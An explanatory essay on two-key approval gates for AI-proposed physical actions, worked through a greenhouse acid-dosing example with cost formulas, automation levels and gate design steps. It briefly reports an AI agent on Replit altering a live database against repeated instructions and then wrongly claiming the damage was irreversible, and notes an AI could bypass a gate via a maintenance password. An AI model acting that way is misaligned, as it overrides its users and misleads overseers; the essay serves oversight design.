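# Two-key approval for physical actions proposed by AI

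## What it means to separate proposing from approving

Two-key approval is a rule under which an AI system may propose a physical action that could cause damage, but only a separate approver, usually a person, can authorize it. For example, an AI system running a tomato greenhouse monitors the temperature, the humidity and the acidity of the irrigation water, and adjusts the equipment accordingly. On a warm morning, it opens a roof vent by another three percent without asking anyone. When the irrigation water becomes too alkaline for the plants, the remedy is to inject concentrated acid into the tank, which the system cannot do without approval. It proposes the dose (400 millilitres of nitric acid, main tank, 10:15) and waits for the grower to approve it.

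The vent motor and the acid pump are both actuators, devices that turn a command into a physical effect, but they differ in how much harm a mistake can do and whether anyone can undo it. A vent that opens too far lets in cold air for a few minutes, until the system corrects it after the next temperature reading. This is a low-risk action, meaning that its worst plausible result is small and the system or the grower can undo it. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo in the time available without unacceptable loss. While an acid overdose is still in the tank, the grower can drain it and lose some water and fertiliser. Once the irrigation pumps have spread it over the roots of several thousand plants, nobody can remove it. The same pump action can therefore be reversible or irreversible, depending on how soon somebody notices the mistake.

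The grower sets an operating envelope in advance, which is the range of settings within which the AI may act without asking. For the vents, it might run from closed to 30 percent open, with a limit on how fast they move. Anything outside the envelope must be submitted as a proposal, a fully specified action that the AI has chosen but cannot carry out itself. An approval gate holds the proposal until the approver accepts it, rejects it or lets it expire. If the AI is able to run the acid pump and is only instructed to ask first, it holds both keys, because it could act without approval.

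Two other safeguards work alongside the gate. An interlock is a fixed mechanism, independent of the AI and the approver, that blocks a command unless a safety condition holds. For example, a relay can cut power to the acid pump whenever no water is flowing, even if the AI and the grower have both agreed to the dose. A safe state is one in which equipment can wait for a decision without harm. For the acid pump, that state is "off", since an afternoon of slightly alkaline water does the plants little damage. The vents may have no safe state on a hot day, because a closed greenhouse can overheat while the grower is at lunch. That is a good reason to keep ordinary vent movements inside the envelope.

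### What the nuclear analogy gets wrong

The image of two keys comes from nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's two-person concept exists so that no one person can launch a nuclear weapon, by accident or out of malice. In a Minuteman missile crew, both operators compare the code in a launch order with a code kept in a sealed envelope, and both must agree that the order is valid. The envelopes are kept in a safe with two locks, and each operator can open only one. Each operator also has a launch key, and they must turn their keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

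This works because the two people are more or less interchangeable. They have equal authority, they look at the same evidence, and neither relies on the other for what they know. They also only have to decide whether the order is authentic. In the greenhouse, the AI writes the proposal that the grower reads. Suppose a worn probe gives the water a pH of 7.5 when the true figure is 5.8. The AI then proposes acid that the plants do not need, and the grower's screen shows pH 7.5 as the reason. The grower can read the proposal carefully and still approve a harmful dose, because the AI and the grower both depend on the same probe. Checking the water with a hand-held meter would protect the crop better than reading the proposal more closely.

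Another difference is that two-key approval restrains only the machine. Neither missile operator can launch alone, but the grower can still walk over to the pump and dose by hand. A closer nuclear analogy may be the permissive action link, a device in or attached to a weapon that prevents arming until someone enters a prescribed code. Whoever has the weapon still needs authorization from elsewhere, in the form of that code.

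Approving an AI's proposals also differs from launching a missile in how often it happens. Missile crews do not routinely turn their keys for a real launch, but an AI can issue proposals all day, and an approver who has said yes two hundred times without mishap has some reason to expect that the next yes will be fine. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The number to watch is the detection rate, the share of harmful proposals that the approver rejects. If it is zero, the approval step adds only delay and perhaps a false sense of safety.

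### From advice to full autonomy

Two-key approval is one point on a range that engineers have been describing since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and they set out ten levels of automation. Their aim, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, was to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or it wasn't. The original table ran to three pages. Most people know a shortened version, which goes roughly like this, with the acid dose as the example:

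| Level | Division of work | The acid dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The grower reads a meter and doses by hand |
| 2 | The computer lists the options | Add acid, change the water, switch fertiliser |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | Two possible doses of acid |
| 4 | The computer recommends one | "Add 400 ml"; the grower works the pump |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The pump runs after the grower says yes |
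| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time | The pump runs at 10:15 unless the grower says no |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports | The grower gets a message afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked | The grower can look up the dose |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to report | The grower may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | The grower has no part in it |

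Two-key approval is level 5 with the added requirement that the machine be unable to act without a person's approval. The levels describe who decides and who acts, but not whether the machine could act without that approval. Level 4 also separates proposing from approving, and in one respect does so more thoroughly. A grower who has to walk to the pump passes the tank on the way and may see that something is wrong. At level 5, the grower can approve with one tap on a phone, miles from the greenhouse.

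Some critics complained that the list gave designers no guidance, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the 1978 report was never meant to. Others object that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control and that level 10 is the natural endpoint. Sheridan himself was later concerned by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. The descriptions are still useful for identifying who has the final say over an action, but they are little help in judging whether that person understands what they are deciding.

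A later model makes that second matter easier to see. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In the greenhouse, the probes gather the data, the AI interprets the data and picks a dose, and the pump delivers it. The grower acts only once, approving the dose before the pump delivers it. The machine does nearly everything that leads up to that decision, so the grower judges a conclusion without having done any of the work behind it. The paper stresses that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A grower who used to dose the tank by hand and now approves doses has a different job, which may well be harder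 to do properly.

### Consent and exception

Levels 5 and 6 on the list differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum on cockpit design, described the same divide as management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person says yes, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person says no. If the grower is on the telephone at 10:15, the acid stays in its drum under management by consent but goes into the tank under management by exception. A gate with a timer that *releases* the action when the time runs out is therefore management by exception, even if the button on the screen is labelled "approve".

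Airliners of that period already mixed the two. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot took an enabling action, the first case Billings knew of in which designers had built management by consent into an aircraft. Flight management systems otherwise flew the whole route as programmed unless the pilots changed the goals, which is management by exception. The A320's flight control computers had full autonomy over the limits on bank angle and angle of attack, which they enforced whatever the pilots wanted, unless the pilots switched off parts of the system or flew below its cutoff values.

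The level therefore applies to each action rather than to the machine as a whole. One computer in our greenhouse might run the vents at level 7, the night heating at level 6 and the acid at level 5, and the grower could move the acid to level 4 while a new probe settles in.

(The aviation vocabulary can mislead on one point. "Envelope protection" in an aircraft keeps the *pilot* from going too far, while an operating envelope in two-key approval limits what the *AI* may do unasked. Billings observed that hard limits of the first sort put the designers in ultimate command. An interlock in a greenhouse has the same effect, and whoever sets its threshold has overruled the grower in advance.)

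The memorandum's case for consent is fairly modest. Consent keeps pilots involved and aware of what the automation is about to do, and it lets them step in if the action is wrong for the moment. Billings also expected consent to matter more as "smart" decision-making systems arrived, since these would need a long period of close monitoring and a requirement to ask would moderate their influence. This 1991 argument applies to present AI almost word for word. So does the reservation that consent has to be informed, and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Adding more requests is unlikely to help, because pilots resent tasks that only check whether they are still in the cockpit, and they find ways around them.

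A function that runs until somebody turns it off is operating by exception or autonomously, not by consent. Billings suggested in an aside that even a yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's nose from side to side, could count as running by consent because pilots can disable it. That stretches the idea of consent too far, because nearly every machine has an off switch.

### Approval, monitoring and the stop button

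Approving an action, watching it and stopping it happen at different times and fail for different reasons, though people often speak of all three as versions of one safeguard, "human oversight."

Approval comes before the machine acts. The machine requests a decision, so the person doesn't need to notice anything unprompted, and if the person is absent, nothing happens. Monitoring takes place while the machine acts, so the person has to spot trouble without a prompt, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation had left operators with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. The machine keeps acting when a monitor looks away, but it waits when an approver does. That wait can be expensive, though it is easy to notice.

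An emergency stop ends an action that has already begun. In the late 1970s, MIT researchers were developing an experimental remote manipulator with an emergency stop button. After the operator pressed it, nothing moved until the operator signalled the machine to continue or return to standby. The operator could also take control by pulling on the control stick, but by then the operator's control arm and the remote arm were in different positions, and someone had to resolve the mismatch first. Stopping works well for a robot arm halfway through a movement, but it does little for a twenty-second acid injection because the acid already injected stays in.

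A dead man's switch, such as the one on a locomotive, stops the machine when the operator collapses or lets go. It shows that somebody is present, but it doesn't show whether that person agrees with what the machine is doing. Similarly, if an approver taps yes without reading the proposal, the approval shows only that someone is present.

A sensible greenhouse would have several of these at once. Approval is worthwhile where damage happens quickly and is hard to undo, and where the equipment can wait in a safe state. Whether it saves enough money to pay for the grower's time can be calculated.

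### Kinds of evidence

The natural comparison for two-key approval is direct automatic control, in which the same machine runs without the second key. Prototypes can show that a gate can be built and that it blocks what its designers meant it to block, but the designers themselves usually act as the approvers. Establishing cause and effect requires controlled experiments, in which researchers plant harmful proposals and count how many the approvers catch. The approvers in these experiments are often volunteers on a simulator, where mistakes cause no real damage. Records of systems in use come from real plants and shifts, but they seldom include a comparison group, and the operator or vendor often decides what to publish. Accident reports trace a failure in more detail than any other source, but they cannot give a failure rate because approvals that went well leave no report. Laws and standards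 establish what authorities require, but not whether it works. Much of the best evidence concerns autopilots and other controllers older than present AI. Its findings about people who approve a machine's proposals probably apply fairly well to AI, but its findings about the proposals themselves apply less well. An older controller with a faulty probe could request the wrong dose, but it could not write a persuasive argument for it.

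## When a second key is worth its cost

A second key adds a burden to every proposal but helps only with the few that are harmful. Under direct automatic control, a share p of the AI's actions turn out harmful and cause a loss L each, while the others each bring a benefit B. The average action is then worth (1 − p)·B − p·L.

Now put an approval gate in the way. The approver rejects a share d of the harmful proposals (the detection rate), so only the remaining 1 − d do damage. The approver also wrongly rejects a share f of the good proposals, and their benefit is lost. Every proposal costs c in review time and w in delay. An average proposal is now worth (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c − w. Subtract the first expression from the second, and approval pays when

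p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·B

On the left is the loss that the approver prevents, and on the right is what the approver costs.

Simpler versions of this rule are common. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. A 30 percent chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20 percent of the loss, but not one that costs 40 percent. This is the inequality above with a perfect approver, who causes no delay and never turns down a good action. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, do not assume perfection. Their criterion for assigning a failure-detection task to a person or a machine requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both. In two-key approval, however, the person joins the machine instead of replacing it.

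### The vent and the acid pump

The figures below are invented to illustrate the greenhouse arithmetic. The review costs assume that the grower earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on the vent review and ten minutes on the acid review.

| Quantity | Vent movement | Acid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposal is harmful (p) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss if it is (L) | $5 | $20,000 |
| Cost of review (c) | $0.50 | $5 |
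| Cost of delay (w) | left out | $10 |
| Share of good proposals wrongly rejected (f) | left out | 0.02 |
| Benefit of a good action (B) | left out | $50 |

For the vent, each approval costs fifty cents of attention and saves at most five cents (0.01 × $5), even with a perfect approver. If the vents move 200 times a day, approval costs $100 a day and prevents at most $10 of damage. It could be worth its cost only if the loss rose above $50, which might happen on a freezing night with seedlings under the vent. The operating envelope should probably be narrower on such nights.

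For the acid, direct automatic control loses an average of $200 per dose. Approval costs about $16 per dose: $5 for the review, $10 for the delay and about $1 for good doses wrongly refused. It is therefore worth its cost if d, the share of bad doses the approver catches, is above about 8 percent. An approver who catches half the bad doses saves an average of $100 per dose, for a net gain of $84.

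Eight percent is a low bar. An approver who only just clears it leaves $184 of the $200 expected loss in place, so the dosing still isn't safe. The inequality also compares approval only with bare automatic control, and there may be a better alternative to both. If the grower fits a small day tank that holds too little acid to do more than $1,000 of damage, the expected loss drops to $10 a dose, and even a perfect approver isn't worth $16. Where L can be reduced like this, I expect that to work better than asking permission, because a small tank limits the damage just as well on the two-hundredth dose as on the first.

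The break-even point also depends on the value of a good dose. If one were worth $5,000 instead of $50, wrongly refused doses would cost about $99 per proposal, and the approver would have to catch 57 percent of harmful doses for approval to break even. Approval also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If a good dose is worth $50 and the approver catches half the harmful ones, approval costs more than it saves once fewer than about one dose in 625 is harmful.

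Showing that the AI has become that good takes a long time. A run of n actions without an error shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to dropping review altogether and asks for about 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. In its own test, 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1 percent, which was good enough for the stakes involved. The grower would need about 1,875 clean doses, or five years at one a day, each checked against something better than the AI's own probe. A software update may restart the count. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a proposed framework not yet tested in use, calls for a new qualification after any change to the model, the prompt or the risk threshold.

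The inequality also treats each proposal separately, although errors can build on one another. If the AI plans today's dose from its own record of yesterday's, an unreviewed mistake in that record can cause another today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. When that harm starts at about a third of the cost of review, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of actions. When it starts at 0.8 of the cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review almost all of them. Without the compounding, neither case would justify any review. However, the model has no detection rate, so every review removes all the harm, which makes review look better than it is.

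*READY or Not* (2026) compared 496 policies for deciding which of an AI agent's cases should go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases under review by 23 percentage points, to 76 percent. At the lower rate, 311 of the policies met the reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

### Why two keys rarely multiply

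If an AI is wrong once in a hundred proposals and the approver misses one in ten of that AI's errors, multiplying the two rates gives an expected one harmful action per thousand proposals. The miss rate must be for the errors this AI makes, and a rate from a test with other errors, such as misplaced decimal points, may not apply to them. Multiplying is safe when the two parties' errors are independent, meaning that whatever misled the AI has no tendency to mislead the approver as well.

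Suppose ten of a thousand acid proposals are harmful. Five come from bad reasoning, such as a dose too large for the tank, and the grower catches 90 percent of those. The other five come from a worn pH probe, and the grower catches none of them because the grower's screen shows the same false reading. On average, the grower catches 45 percent of the harmful doses instead of 90 percent, so 5.5 go through instead of one.

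A second approver looking at the same screen would help very little. If that person also catches 90 percent of the reasoning errors, independently of the first, the two together catch 99 percent of them but none of the probe errors. This raises d from 45 to 49.5 percent, which is worth $9 per dose with the acid figures. A hand-held meter that exposes 90 percent of the probe errors raises d from 45 to 90 percent, which is worth $90 per dose.

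Layer of protection analysis, which safety engineers use to judge whether a chemical plant has enough safeguards, requires each layer to be independent of the others and of the control system. The laboratory of the UK Health and Safety Executive notes in a set of slides (HSE, 2016) that an operator often both controls the process and guards against its failures, and that demonstrating the operator's independence is "problematic". An approver who sees only the AI's measurements has an even weaker claim to independence.

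An approver can pick up an AI's error from its reasons as easily as from its readings. An AI that has misjudged a dose can also give a sensible-looking argument for it, and the approver may start from that argument instead of checking the tank. *Counting the Bandages* cites a finding from code review with large language models, in which removing misleading background information restored detection but warning about it did not. The result may not carry over to growers, but it takes little effort to have the grower take a reading before seeing the AI's reasons.

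### Sagan's argument about added checkers

Adding a checker can also change how everybody else behaves. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could reduce security, for three reasons. A fault in an added component can disable the whole system, as when a guard secretly works for the attackers. People may shirk when they know others are checking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks.

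Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, used NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspected that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. That may be right, but if all the reviewers worked from the same drawings, a shared error would explain the crash equally well.

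Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion depended on the strength of these effects, for which no public data existed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The table shows the results of both versions, assuming that the force fails only if every guard fails and that the guards fail independently.

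| Guards | Each guard, Sagan's version | Whole force, Sagan's version | Whole force, Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Even in Sagan's version, the second guard helps. Shirking removes about half of the improvement that two fully attentive guards would bring, and the collapse comes only as more guards are added. For two-key approval, this is a stronger argument against a third and fourth signature than against the second key.

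Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders made the system backfire, and shirking then made the damage worse. Shirking by itself wasted guards but didn't cause a backfire. The result on shirking depends partly on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 percent. The simulation still suggests looking for shared failures before worrying about shirking.

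An approver who shirks lowers d in the inequality, but also lowers c, because a careless review is quick. A failing approval step can therefore look efficient. In one comparison in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers who overrated the drafter saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra defects they let through took up 135 minutes later.

The added risk-taking comes from the people around the AI, not the AI itself, and it raises p, the share of proposals that are harmful. A developer may test an update less because "a human signs off on everything", or the grower may put off replacing the probe. Approval then reduces the damage only if p rises by a factor of less than 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of harmful proposals the approver catches. If the approver catches half the bad doses, harmful proposals would have to more than double before the greenhouse was worse off than under direct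 control, leaving aside the burden of review. If the approver catches 8 percent, an increase of about 9 percent is enough, so a weak approver is a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

Norman added a fourth problem: dedicated workers get around safeguards that keep them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors with wastebaskets. A grower with forty requests to approve before breakfast might well set up a phone shortcut to approve them automatically.

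### How many requests a person can answer

Suppose a company runs 600 machines, each machine requests approval once an hour, and each request takes one minute to review. That is 600 minutes of review every hour, which would fully occupy ten reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general rule that the number of outputs multiplied by the time per review cannot exceed the reviewers' available time.

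Ten reviewers are not really enough, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use idle time at nine o'clock to handle requests that arrive at ten. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, used a standard result from queueing theory to model people reviewing AI output. The average wait is the average length of a review multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and by a factor that grows with the variability of review times. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

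With twelve reviewers, each is busy 83 percent of the time. If each has a separate queue and review times vary moderately, a request waits about five minutes on average. If all twelve share one queue, the average wait falls to about 13 seconds. If reviewers with separate queues are busy 95 percent of the time, the average wait rises to 19 minutes. The delay cost w in the inequality therefore depends on staffing as well as the machine.

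Suppose a cold front reaches every greenhouse at once and each machine sends six requests an hour. The twelve reviewers can clear only 720 of the 3,600 requests that arrive each hour. After one hour, 2,880 are waiting, which is another four hours of work. Waymo's driverless cars produced a backlog of this kind when a power cut disabled traffic lights. Keeping up would take sixty reviewers, with no spare capacity, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

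The reviewers could also speed up. At ten seconds per request, twelve people could clear all 3,600, but nobody can check a tank with a meter in ten seconds. Suppose their detection rate falls from 50 to 10 percent, while one proposal in a hundred is still harmful. In the busy hour, they would catch about four harmful proposals and miss about 32, compared with three caught and three missed in an ordinary hour. A manager who sees only the number of caught errors would notice little difference. *Flow-by-Flow* describes the same problem, in which institutions respond to the errors they detect while undetected errors grow with volume.

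Rushing can be a rational response to a long queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a rational reviewer checks only items whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. In one of their numerical examples, a riskier mix of work raised it from about 11 to 33 percent, so the reviewer approved items with nearly a one-in-three chance of error without checking them. These are theoretical results with chosen parameters, but they explain why telling reviewers to be more careful may do little while the queue stays long.

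Controlling how many requests arrive works better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers. For the 600 machines, a wider operating envelope might eliminate most requests. If nine in ten of the 3,600 requests are vent movements that should never have needed approval, 360 remain, and eight reviewers can handle those with time to spare.

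If there are still too many proposals to review, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends starting with those that have the largest expected saving, after allowing for the reviewer's own errors, and stopping when the saving reaches zero. This ranking depends on a good estimate of each proposal's risk, though, and a mistake that the AI makes with great confidence will be near the bottom of the list.

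### When waiting does the damage

If nobody answers before the timeout and the equipment has a safe state, the system should cancel the proposal and leave the equipment in that state. The acid pump stays off, and the AI has to take a new reading before it proposes another dose, because a dose that was right at 10:15 may be wrong at noon. Similarly, the framework for financial documents sends a document to review or quarantine after a timeout instead of processing it automatically. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar design in LookOut, a program that offered to make calendar appointments from emails. If the user ignored the offer, it disappeared. The program waited longer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted the appointment.

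Cancelling is cheap for invoices and appointments, but it can be ruinous when there is no safe state. Let H be the harm from doing nothing when the proposed action was needed. If silence means only that the approver is away, releasing the action does less expected damage than cancelling it when

(1 − p)·H > p·L

For the acid, H is the $50 benefit of a good dose, so the left side is about $50 and the right side is $200, and the timeout should cancel the dose. Now suppose that on a hot day the AI proposes opening the vents fully, far outside the envelope. If the proposal is right and nobody acts, the crop loses $30,000. If it is wrong, the cold air costs $500. Even with a 5 percent chance of error, the expected loss is $28,500 from cancelling and $25 from releasing. The timeout should therefore open the vents and alert the grower, which is management by exception, and the screen should show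 this.

The timeout can also trigger a smaller action than the one the AI proposed. For example, opening the vents halfway may keep the plants alive for another hour while the AI calls the grower again. A limited, reversible fallback like this is usually better than the full proposal, provided someone has designed and tested it in advance.

The timeout also has an upper limit. If a closed greenhouse reaches a damaging temperature in 25 minutes and the vents take five minutes to open, the gate can hold the request for at most 20 minutes. A deputy helps if the grower often misses calls. If each of them answers in time nine times out of ten, both miss only one request in a hundred, or more if they share a phone network that sometimes goes down.

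Some damage happens before anyone could read a message. If gas is leaking into the boiler room, a detector should close the valve at once through an interlock, with no proposal and no timeout. A person sets the threshold beforehand and decides afterwards whether it is safe to reopen the valve, since reopening can wait for approval. Putting a person formally in charge of an event that is over in two seconds gives them no real control over it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) questioned the usual practice of automating a process and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, because this can expand the operator's problems instead of eliminating them.

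Timeouts and staffing also interact. If the 2,880 unanswered requests expire, four-fifths of the proposed actions never happen under management by consent, but happen without review under management by exception. A company should know which rule it has chosen before the cold front arrives.

### What the inequality leaves out

In the inequality, a dollar counts the same whoever loses it. The grower pays for review, but a neighbour downstream may pay for an acid spill. If the grower counts only the loss to the tomatoes, L is too small and approval looks less worthwhile than it is. Expected cost also does not account for the risk of ruin. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but only the $1 million loss can close the greenhouse, so a small grower may reasonably pay for more review than the inequality justifies.

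Responsibility doesn't fit into it easily either. *Flow-by-Flow* assumes that reviewers or the organisations that deploy the AI remain accountable and cannot escape that duty by blaming the machine. But someone who signs an approval can be blamed for the outcome without having any control over it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the authority and means to intervene and change the outcome. If the owner pays per approval, or demands a written explanation for every rejection, the grower has that authority only on paper.

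People also have a right to refuse that doesn't depend on catching errors. Suppose the AI proposes to fog a greenhouse bay with a pesticide while someone is pruning in it. The dose may be correct, the product legal and the risk to the worker very small. Under the inequality, this is a good proposal, and a "no" is a wrongful rejection that costs B. The worker is still entitled to say no, however accurate the AI becomes.

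## How approval gates are built and tested

The grower can block the acid pump only if it cannot run without their approval. A gate that enforces this has about nine steps, each of which prevents a particular way an approval can go wrong.

### The acid dose, step by step

At 10:05 the AI reads a pH of 7.5 in the main tank and concludes that the water needs acid. It sends the gate a record with every detail filled in:

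| Field | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Action | Run the acid pump for 20 seconds |
| Amount and target | 400 ml of nitric acid, main tank |
| Start | 10:15 |
| Evidence | pH 7.5 from the tank probe at 10:05 |
| Conditions that must hold | Tank at least 90 percent full, irrigation off, no acid taken from the drum since 7:00 |

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, contrasts this kind of record with a bare goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone". An agent given a goal and working credentials picks the targets and values as it acts, so nobody can review them first. A grower who approves "correct the pH" has approved whatever dose the AI later chooses, whether 400 millilitres or 4,000.

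The gate then runs fixed checks, written in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. They confirm that the tank exists, that 400 millilitres is within the pump's limit, and that this AI is allowed to propose adding acid. Without these checks, the grower has to catch misplaced decimal points as well as bad judgement.

Fixed checks can also cover the evidence behind a proposal. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a review from the company Or founded, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop: 0.30 for the delay before it brakes, 0.45 for the braking and 0.20 as a margin. If something blocks its view and its sensors can confirm only 0.80 metres of clear floor, the gate should refuse the move. A filter for harmful instructions would pass it, because "move to the target pallet" is harmless, and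 a motor controller that relies on an out-of-date map might pass it too. For the acid, the gate could refuse any proposal whose pH reading is more than ten minutes old, or require a second probe to agree. A second probe would expose the worn one that misled the AI and the grower, unless both probes had worn in the same way.

Next, the gate assigns the action a risk class, which determines whether the gate runs it, sends it to a person for approval or blocks it. The AI shouldn't choose the class, because the same error that led it to misjudge the dose may also lead it to misjudge the danger. Without classes, the gate would have to send the grower every action, including 200 vent movements a day, or none.

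The grower's phone then shows the amount, the tank, the reading and its age, and what happens if nobody answers. The gate should build this screen from the record. If the AI writes a summary instead, the grower may see "small pH correction" when the recorded amount is 4,000 millilitres.

At 10:12 the grower approves. The gate binds the approval to this exact record by computing a digest, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the record. In UT Austin's version, the approval also contains the approver's identity, the time and a random number that works only once. Without the digest, the AI could change the dose after 10:12 and the old approval would cover the new amount. This could happen without bad intent because, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), agents turn a request into a plan and the plan into a command,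 so an approval may belong to an earlier version than the one that runs.

In the slides, the approval also expires after 15 minutes. This limit is separate from the timeout on an unanswered request, because it applies after the grower has said yes. Without it, an approval given at 10:12 a.m. could release the acid at 4 p.m., after somebody has refilled the tank. Fifteen minutes may be reasonable for a large tank of water but would be far too long for a robot arm working near people.

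Just before the pump starts, the gate checks the equipment again. If a worker added acid by hand at 10:13, the approval is still fresh and the record hasn't changed, but the tank no longer needs 400 millilitres. A scale under the acid drum would reveal that some acid has gone. The gate should then cancel the dose and have the AI prepare a new proposal, which needs a new approval. Without this second check, the grower's decision applies to a tank that no longer exists in the same state. (Google's AI for data-centre cooling also had two layers of checks, one in the cloud and one on site.)

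A separate process now runs the pump, using a controller password that the AI does not have. If the AI had the password, it could skip all the earlier steps. The process marks the approval as used before it sends the command. Otherwise, a lost reply could make it send the command twice, and the tank would get 800 millilitres instead of 400.

The last step is to log the record, the approver, both checks and the measured result. The result should come from a flow meter or the drum's weight, not from the AI's account. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the probe, the AI, the gate or the grower was at fault for a bad dose, and the AI may plan tomorrow's dose around acid that never reached the tank.

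Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small version of this sequence for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, and exactly one succeeded. Another 49 tests, covering fixed cases and the life cycle of an approval, also produced the specified results. This is decent evidence that single-use approvals can work in software, although everything ran in a small test system and moved no equipment. Wu and colleagues also say that such a gate does not ensure that the evidence is true, that the device does what the command specifies, or that every route to the device goes through the gate. The last condition could easily fail in a greenhouse. If the pump controller has a maintenance page with a factory password, the AI may be able to bypass all nine steps.

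### Why the rule belongs outside the AI

A much simpler design is to write "always ask before dosing acid" in the AI's instructions. UT Austin illustrates the weakness of this design with an incident from July 2025. A user of Replit, a platform on which AI agents write software, had repeatedly told an agent not to change anything. On the ninth day of the project, the agent changed the live database anyway, deleting records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then reported that the damage could not be undone, but a restore worked. The ban on changes existed only in the user's instructions, and the agent's credentials still gave it access to the live data.

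An instruction is one of many influences on what a model does, and the model may misread it, lose track of it in a long task or give more weight to something else. If the greenhouse AI had 50 chances a day to dose acid and followed the rule to ask first 99.9 percent of the time, it would dose without asking about once every 20 days. Whether it follows the rule matters much less if it doesn't have the pump password. The instruction is still useful, because an AI given the rule will probably make fewer pointless proposals.

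Telling the model how serious each mistake would be is not a reliable substitute either. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites one study in which stated penalties barely changed how often models declined to act, and another in which models adjusted in the right direction but remained far from the best policy. In a third, this information improved decisions about when to call a person, mainly in models that reason before they answer. Newer models may therefore respond better to such instructions, but that would not guarantee correct decisions.

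A second model can check the first, but it needs testing like any other approver. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a detection rate of 16 percent, and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A current model would very likely do better, but somebody would have to measure its detection rate again after every update. By contrast, a program that checks each move against the rules of the puzzle blocks an invalid plan no matter which model wrote it. A greenhouse lacks the short, complete list of rules that a block puzzle has, so some questions have to go to a person.

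### Choosing by reversibility and impact

The simplest way to select those questions is to use a fixed list. UT Austin sorts actions into five tiers based on their consequences and reversibility. The greenhouse examples in the table are additions to UT Austin's tiers.

| Tier | Default control | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Read the pH probe |
| Local and reversible | Automatic | Open a vent by 3 percent |
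| Shared and reversible | Notify people | Change the temperature in a shared bay |
| External and consequential | One person approves the exact action | Add 400 ml of acid to the tank |
| Irreversible or destructive | Two people, or an emergency procedure with extra logging | Discard the whole nutrient supply |

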